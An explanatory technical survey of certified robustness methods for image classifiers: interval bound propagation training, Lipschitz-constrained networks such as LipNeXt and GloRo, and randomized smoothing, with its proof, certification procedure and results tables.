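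loss = κ × (loss on the unperturbed scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1, which is natural training, and gradually lowers κ to 1/2. Tests without the gradual rise in ε confirmed that the rise was necessary. Tests also showed that training at a larger radius than the one used for testing can give better results.

The early versions raised ε over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* credits work from 2021 with shortening this phase through better starting weights, an added penalty term and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Each IBP epoch is fast. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for natural training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps and two minutes for a later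 version of Wong and Kolter's method.

Looser bounds do not in themselves help training, and bounds that are too wide can make it fail. In one experiment, Jovanović and colleagues widened each interval by a fixed amount on both sides before every ReLU. With an extra 0.01, an MNIST network reached 85.4% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3, but with an extra 5 it reached 13.4%. Several variants ended at 11.3% in all four runs, about the score of a network that classifies every image as "1".

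### The paradox of certified training

Replacing IBP in the loss with a tighter bound seems natural. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five bounds, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 using the bound it was trained with. They measured each bound's tightness by applying it to a naturally trained network, plotting the share of certified images against the radius, and taking the area under the curve.

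| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous loss | Sensitivity to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

The loosest bound gave the best result. The pattern was similar on three other image datasets, although CROWN-IBP beat IBP 41.1% to 40.4% on one network for pictures of clothing.

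The most informative comparison is between IBP and hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP on every network. hBox keeps exact formulas through affine layers and unambiguous ReLUs, and uses an interval for each ambiguous ReLU. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training always found the best possible weights, a provably tighter bound could never lead to lower certified accuracy. hBox's poor result must therefore come from the gradient-based search for weights.

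Some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, and the bound's slope with respect to that weight can't be used to predict the jump. One example is the single-neuron network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the trained weight. For every w up to 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and IBP gives exactly this value. CROWN also gives 1 when w is zero or negative, because it uses the lower line h ≥ 0. When w is positive, CROWN uses h ≥ z instead, and its lower bound on y becomes w. A training step from w = −0.01 to w = 0.01 therefore drops the CROWN bound from 1 to 0.01, although the network is as stable as before. In a large network, the bound can jump this way at any ambiguous ReLU.

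Wong and Kolter's bound changes continuously with the weights, but in a complicated way. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ and derived the output limits as a function of δ. Under IBP, the limits are piecewise linear. Under Wong and Kolter's bound or CROWN, they are ratios of polynomials, with degree at most 60,000 for a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each. Such a loss can have many small dips in which training gets stuck.

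Jovanović and colleagues then tried to repair the tighter bounds, but none of their modified versions trained better than IBP. For example, fixing CROWN's lower line to prevent the switching made the bound looser and caused it to jump somewhere else.

Each network had been certified with its own training bound, which might have failed to certify stable networks trained with tighter bounds. Balauca and colleagues therefore applied the same complete verifier to every network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP training still led CROWN training by 77.2% to 66.7%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the lead was only one percentage point. The paradox therefore remains under a common verifier, but its size depends on the radius.

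Jumps and sensitivity may not be the whole explanation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also cites evidence that IBP training produces networks that intervals pass through with little loss of precision, and that training with other bounds does not.

### Attempts to train with tighter bounds

Balauca and colleagues tried to keep the tight bound and smooth the loss instead. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights θ by its average over slightly altered weights:

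smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Training adds the noise to the weights, whereas randomized smoothing adds it to the input. In the one-neuron example, the jump at w = 0 becomes a steep but continuous slope, which passes through about 0.5 when σ is small. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss has no jumps or corners, provided that the original loss does not grow too fast. They also prove that the smoothed loss has shallower dips than the original. On a small convolutional network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad dip in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

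The average loss over random changes to the weights can't be computed exactly, so researchers have tested two approximations. PGPE changes the weights in random directions, compares the loss on opposite sides and moves towards the lower values. It needs no gradients, so it works with bounds that have none. But with 256 samples, it explores only 128 directions at a time, far fewer than the number of weights. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two altered sets of weights. It runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it does not always recover the true slope where the loss jumps.

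With PGPE, training on CROWN bounds gave better results than training on IBP bounds in all four settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the smaller radii, CROWN with PGPE also beat IBP with ordinary gradients, but by only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. At the larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients was ahead by about three points. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide.

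RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 parameters reached 45.4% certified accuracy with IBP and 54.9% with smoothed CROWN bounds. However, CROWN with ordinary gradients reached 53.2%, so most of the gain came from the tighter bound, not the smoothing. Gowal and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2018, when Wong and Kolter's approach beat IBP only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The rule that loose bounds train best is therefore much more reliable at large radii than at small ones.

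The main obstacle at small radii is now the amount of computation required. A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.3% with smoothed CROWN bounds, while a seven-layer network with 17 million parameters reached 56.0% with plain IBP. Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer network with CROWN because the bounds took too much computation. A loss that mixes IBP bounds with attacks reached 63.2% on that network.

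### Networks and datasets within reach in 2026

CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, is the standard test network for certified training. De Palma trained it with a mixed loss on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes), and ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table compares these results with the best that Gowal and colleagues obtained with IBP in 2018.

| Images | l-infinity radius | Certified accuracy, Gowal and colleagues (2018) | Certified accuracy, De Palma (2026) | Clean accuracy, De Palma (2026) |
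|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 50.0% | 64.4% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.0% | 35.1% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | not tested | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 6.1% | 14.1% | 28.6% |

The 6.1% comes from IBP alone because an exact solver was too slow for that network, so its true robust accuracy may have been somewhat higher. Certified accuracy has still clearly risen at the small radii, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it has gained only three percentage points in eight years. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also finds that progress has stalled at this radius, where carefully tuned plain IBP is still competitive.

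A builder can therefore expect useful deterministic guarantees from bound propagation for small images, radii of about 2/255 and networks with up to roughly 17 million parameters. De Palma's network already misclassifies most unperturbed images from the reduced-size ImageNet, and ordinary ImageNet photographs have twelve times as many values. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at radii such as 8/255, where methods based on Lipschitz constants do better. These methods also work on much larger networks for l2 balls. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified ImageNet models with a billion parameters.

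## Building networks whose outputs cannot change quickly

A Lipschitz network is built with a known limit on how fast its class scores can change anywhere, so the certificate for an input follows from the scores alone. Bound propagation, by contrast, has to calculate for every new input how far a perturbation can push each neuron.

### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores, or logits, for an input x. F has an l2 Lipschitz constant of L if, for all inputs x and x′,

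‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖.

An attacker who changes the input by δ can therefore move the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the gap m between the top score and another score. The shortest way is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, a change of length √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The prediction cannot change while L‖δ‖ is smaller than this, so

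certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (L√2).

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image the scores 3.1 for "panda", 2.4 for "gibbon" and 0.5 for "goldfinch". The margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/1.414 = 0.495. With L = 10, the same scores would give a radius of only 0.05.

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for other norms. For l-infinity, the factor √2 becomes 2, because the top score can fall by Lε while the second-highest score rises by Lε.

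Researchers usually test these networks at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). These radii are small. At 36/255, an attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by only 0.65 of an 8-bit intensity level.

### Why an ordinary network gives a useless bound

A standard network of affine layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. The simplest way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the layers. A ReLU's constant is 1, and an affine layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

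The product is a valid upper limit but usually far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most. For example, one layer might multiply its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and after a ReLU, the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers only apply a ReLU to each value, so the true constant is 1. With three such pairs in a row, the product is a million, and the panda's certified radius falls from 0.495 to less than a millionth.

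A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not give most ordinary networks useful certificates, because their true constants are large too. Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. The margin of ResNet-56, a standard network, was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate could have a larger radius. The other network, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 from a margin of only 0.34.

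### Layers that preserve length

Most Lipschitz networks for l2 use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A stack of them also has a constant of 1, so multiplying the layer norms does not overestimate it.

An ordinary training step would leave the matrices no longer orthogonal. One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality. Parseval networks used such a penalty in 2017, but it keeps the matrices only close to orthogonal, so the builder cannot assume that L = 1.

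A stricter method computes each weight matrix from free parameters by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix and θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. If θ is a 2 × 2 matrix, W is a rotation, and training can change only its angle. The formula makes training slower, but once training ends, the builder can usually compute W once and store it. Convolutions are harder to handle. BRONet, a 2025 network, performs them with Fourier transforms, which add computation to every layer.

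A third option is to change the training step. *LipNeXt* starts from orthogonal matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by a small rotation. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a series approximate it well, which requires at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still build up, so training replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

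LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. The paper proves that, if images wrap around at the edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. The network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting a quarter of its channels, in equal parts up, down, left and right. Without these shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

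The choice of activation also matters because a ReLU can shorten the vectors passing through it. For example, it turns the pair (−3, 2) into (0, 2). Over many layers, this shrinkage weakens the network's response to its input and makes large margins harder to reach. GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups, turns the same pair into (2, −3) and keeps its length. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Sorting pairs instead lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 only from 73.2% to 72.7%.

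These networks can't use the standard attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so the rate at which its output can change increases without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For other architectures, *Orthogonium* (2026) provides orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework.

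### A different design for l-infinity

Orthogonal layers limit l-infinity changes less tightly than l2 changes. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn an input change of (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), which increases the largest coordinate change from 1 to 1.41. In a network designed for l-infinity balls, each neuron's output must change by no more than the largest change among its inputs.

Each neuron in SortNet adds a constant to each input, takes absolute values, sorts the results and outputs a weighted sum of them. The absolute values of the weights total at most 1. If every input moves by at most ε, every sorted value also moves by at most ε, and so does the weighted sum. The same bound holds through every layer, so the whole network has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

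De Palma compares SortNet's published results with a ReLU network from a single run of his own method.

| Images | l-infinity radius | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified | ReLU network, clean | ReLU network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.7% | 56.9% | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.7% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 27.9% |
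| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 14.8% | 9.5% | 28.2% | 14.0% |

At radius 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is about five percentage points higher than that of De Palma's method, and its clean accuracy is almost the same. Repeated runs of De Palma's method give its average certified accuracy at this radius to within about half a point, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gap. At the smaller radii, SortNet is well behind on both measures.

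### Training for large margins, and the option to abstain

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, which make its certified radii too small to be useful. Training therefore has to reward margins of at least L√2 × ε, the size needed for a certificate at radius ε.

GloRo networks, short for "globally robust", do this with an extra class, ⊥, which means "abstain". Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced them in 2021. As Brau and colleagues describe the method, the extra class has the score

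F_⊥(x) = runner-up score + L√2 × ε.

This score is the highest exactly when the margin is too small for a certificate. For the panda image at ε = 36/255, it is 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, which is below the panda score of 3.1, so the network outputs "panda". At ε = 1, it is 2.4 + 1.41 = 3.81, so the network abstains. Training applies cross-entropy to all the scores, including that of ⊥, so the true class has to score higher than ⊥ as well as the other classes. LipNeXt uses a later variant, EMMA, which adjusts the required margin to the current closest rival class.

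The extra class also allows a guarantee for the whole input space. An ordinary certificate proves only local robustness, around one input. A classifier that predicts more than one class cannot be locally robust everywhere, because inputs beside the boundary between two classes change class after a tiny perturbation. Cullen and colleagues define a classifier that may abstain as globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same class or abstains on at least one.

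A GloRo network meets this definition. If it answers on two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same class, because its certificate of radius ε at the first input guarantees that the top-scoring class is the same at the second. The network therefore abstains on a band of inputs between any two classes.

An attacker who starts from an image with a certified answer and changes it by at most ε can make the network abstain, but cannot make it predict a different class. The user therefore needs a plan for abstentions, such as sending the image to a person.

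### Results for l2 balls

The results below come from *LipNeXt*, which also lists results for earlier networks. Cayley Large, from 2021, uses a formula to compute its orthogonal matrices. "Generated images" means that the network was also trained on images from a diffusion model, a program that learns to produce new pictures resembling its training data.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
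|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
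| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. The paper attributes the drop to robust overfitting on a small dataset, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but less so on new ones. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255.

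The training data mattered more than the type of layer. With generated images, seven other ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant all reached between 76.4% and 78.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Adding data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

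LipNeXt trained separate networks on full-size ImageNet photographs for two radii. LiResNet is an earlier convolutional network that estimates its layers' Lipschitz constants and penalises large ones.

| Network on ImageNet | Parameters | Generated images | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
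| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The paper's claimed lead of three points at 36/255 holds only against networks trained without generated images. When trained with them, BRONet comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt, which has 23 times as many parameters. The 22.4% at a radius of 1 is a clear advance for Lipschitz networks, but far below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019 with randomized smoothing, whose certificates are only probabilistic.

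Larger networks may narrow this gap. Making LipNeXt's layers four times as wide, which takes about 16 times as many parameters, raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64.

### What a certificate costs

| Route | Computation for one certificate |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | one pass through the network |
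| IBP | about two passes |
| Branch and bound | on average about 11 seconds at 2/255 and 1 second at 8/255, for De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks |
| Randomized smoothing | thousands to tens of thousands of passes |

The branch-and-bound times are averages calculated from De Palma's estimates for the whole test set on one graphics processor. Murray certified entire test sets in milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, using networks without convolutions (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026). For networks of equal size, the number of passes implies a far larger advantage over smoothing than the tenfold one Cullen and colleagues give.

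Certifying a Lipschitz network's predictions takes little computation because its architecture and training already limit how quickly its outputs can change. This need not add much training time. On eight H100 graphics processors, the billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt is efficient because it avoids Fourier transforms and trains stably with low-precision numbers.

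Every certificate also depends on the same value of L, so an error in L affects them all. This matters most for networks such as GloRo and LiResNet, which estimate their layers' norms by power iteration. That method approaches the true norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and every certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a safer choice, because it approaches the norm from above.

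## Certifying a prediction by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, so it can certify a prediction without examining the network's weights or neurons. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the noisy copies are almost the same as before, so the vote shares change only a little. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest possible change in these shares.

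### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Let f be the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + noise) = c ) is highest.

The defence adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each value in the input. The builder chooses σ once and uses it for all inputs.

Suppose that f labels noisy copies of x as class A with probability p_A, and as the runner-up class B with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an l2 size below

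R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal, converts that probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of an image "panda" 80% of the time, "gibbon" 15% and "goldfinch" 5%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04, so R = 0.25 × 1.88 = 0.47. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

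The formula depends on f only through the two probabilities, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the "black-box" property of smoothing. The formula therefore holds even for a base classifier whose output changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet photograph by an l2 distance of about σ√d = 194, while the certified radius is usually below 2. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial one.

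### Proof for two classes

Suppose we know only that f labels noisy copies of x as A with probability p_A, which is above one half. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x, and g still returns A if f labels more than half of them as A. To prove that the prediction is stable, we take the base classifier with the same p_A that labels the smallest share of the new copies as A, and find when that share still exceeds one half.

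**Step 1: compare the clouds.** At any point z, divide the density of the new cloud by the density of the old one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio is

exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) ),

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.

**The second step is to find the worst classifier.** Label A must cover a share p_A of the old cloud. To make its share of the new cloud as small as possible, we assign it to the points with the lowest ratios first. These points fill a half-space S, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the worst classifier is linear.

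No other region does worse. Let t be the ratio at the boundary of S, and let S′ be another region that covers at least as much of the old cloud. S′ omits some part of S and adds some part outside it, and the added part has at least as much weight in the old cloud as the omitted part. In the new cloud, the added part has at least t times its old weight, because every ratio outside S is above t. The omitted part has at most t times its old weight. S′ therefore covers at least as much of the new cloud as S does. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test for telling two distributions apart.

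**Step 3: calculate the new share.** Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, because then a share p_A of the old cloud falls short of it. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves

new share of A = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

**Step 4: compare the bound with one half.** Φ exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive, so g still returns A whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This completes the proof.

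With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary lies 1.16 away from x. A perturbation of size 0.5 lowers A's share of the vote to 91% at worst, one of size 1.0 lowers it to 63% at worst, and one of size 1.16 can produce a tie.

With more than two classes, the worst case has two half-spaces on opposite sides, one labelled A and one labelled B. When the attacker shifts the input by δ, the share of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and the share of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The first bound stays above the second as long as ‖δ‖ is below the theorem's R.

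The same radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues credit Salman, Levine and others with the later result that, for each class, Φ⁻¹(share of the vote) has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. An attacker can therefore lower this quantity by at most ‖δ‖/σ for A and raise it by at most ‖δ‖/σ for B. Smoothing thus puts a Lipschitz limit on any classifier without changing its architecture, whereas the networks of the previous section need special layers to obtain one.

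### In what sense the radius is the best possible

The radius R is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger ball from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation larger than R, the worst-case classifier from the proof has exactly the observed probabilities at x but makes g change its prediction.

Earlier proofs gave valid but smaller radii, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the formula of PixelDP, an earlier method based on differential privacy, gives a radius of 0.28 instead of 1.16.

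Although the radius R is tight, a particular classifier may have no attack just beyond it, and can be far more stable than its certificate guarantees. A two-class linear base classifier does have an attack just beyond R, because smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and R equals the distance to its boundary.

Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. Let f return B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, B gets 46% of the noisy votes and A gets 54%. Moving x in either direction only lowers B's share, so g returns A for every input and no attack can succeed. The theorem still certifies a radius of only Φ⁻¹(0.54) = 0.1 at x = 0, because a linear classifier would also give A 54% of the votes at a distance of 0.1 from its boundary.

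To see how loose the certified radius R is for a real network, Cohen and colleagues used a variant of PGD to attack a smoothed ImageNet classifier, searching beyond R around each correctly classified image. They found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so the true radius is less than twice the certified one for about half of the images. The failed attacks do not show how stable the other half are.

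### The certification procedure

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A from samples and certify the prediction in four steps, with a failure probability α that the user chooses.

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class. This is the candidate for A.
2. Run it on a large number n of fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes k for the candidate.
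3. From k and n, calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample must be fresh because a class can win the first vote partly by luck, and a bound computed from the same votes would be too high with probability greater than α. If the wrong class wins the first vote, it will almost certainly get less than half of the second vote, and the procedure abstains.

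Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistical software can evaluate directly.

The table works through the procedure for σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

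| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on p_A | Inverse normal | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 70,000 | 0.6955 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | not needed | abstains |

The last 1% of the votes has a large effect on the radius. Going from 70,000 votes to 90,000 adds 0.37 to the radius, while going from 99,000 to 100,000 adds twice as much.

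Step 4 uses the short formula, which assumes that all the remaining votes could go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues chose it because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class. The assumption weakens the certificate when those votes are scattered. For example, if the candidate gets 45% and the runner-up 20%, the procedure abstains although the candidate is clearly ahead. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) describes an alternative that bounds each class separately and divides α among them. With 100,000 samples and ten classes, this would certify a radius of about 0.17 in the example.

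### The ceiling that the sample size imposes

If every noisy copy gets the same label, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which pⁿ = α. The largest radius that the procedure can ever return is therefore

maximum radius = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This holds even for a classifier that always returns the same class, and so is stable at any distance, because n matching votes cannot rule out that a few later votes would differ.

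| Samples n | Ceiling at α = 0.001 | Ceiling for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and a radius of 5σ takes about 24 million. Getting a larger radius requires raising σ instead.

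With 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs takes more than 1,500 processor-hours.

Predicting with g takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues test whether the top class leads the runner-up by more than chance would plausibly produce if the two were equally likely, and abstain if it does not. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, a prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 samples it abstained on 1%, but accuracy rose only to 69%, because most of the abstentions with 100 samples were on images that g misclassifies.

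The certificate guarantees that A stays ahead inside the ball, but its lead can be tiny near the edge. An attacker who finds a point where the lead is tiny can make this quick procedure abstain most of the time, even though the smoothed classifier still favours A. If abstentions would do harm, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the lead stays above a chosen margin.

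### The results of 2019 and the choice of σ

A certificate is useful only if the base classifier labels noisy images correctly, and a network trained on clean photographs has had no training on images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy copies of the training images, using the same σ as in the later vote. Certified accuracy fell when they trained with a different σ, and it fell more when the training noise was too low than when it was too high.

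The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with 500 test photographs certified. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a 110-layer network of the same family and the full test set. The column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
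| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The zeros appear because each noise level puts a ceiling on the certified radius. At σ = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.95, however clear the vote. The paper's summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, with 57% clean accuracy, but this is an error because the ceiling at that noise level is 1.91. The result belongs to σ = 1, where clean accuracy is 44%.

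With only 500 photographs, the ImageNet figures are uncertain by up to about four percentage points either way. They were a large step in 2019, when no other method could certify full-size ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a small network that Wong, Kolter and others had trained using their proven bound and released in 2018. Smoothing with the same small architecture certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing with the 110-layer network certified more at every radius. The released network's advantage was that its certificates were deterministic.

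A larger σ lowers the share of the vote that the top class needs, but it also hides more of the image's content, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. To certify a radius r, the top class needs a share of at least Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5, this is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1. On ImageNet, 73% of the correctly classified photographs met the requirement for r = 0.5 at σ = 0.25, and 86% met it at σ = 1. But fewer photographs were classified correctly at σ = 1, so certified accuracy was 11 points lower than at σ = 0.25.

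It therefore makes sense to choose the target radius r before choosing σ. The tables suggest starting with σ at about half the radius for large photographs and about equal to the radius for CIFAR-10. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, a σ below r/3.81 cannot certify radius r. Because each classifier uses one σ, anyone who wants good results at several radii has to compromise or train several classifiers.

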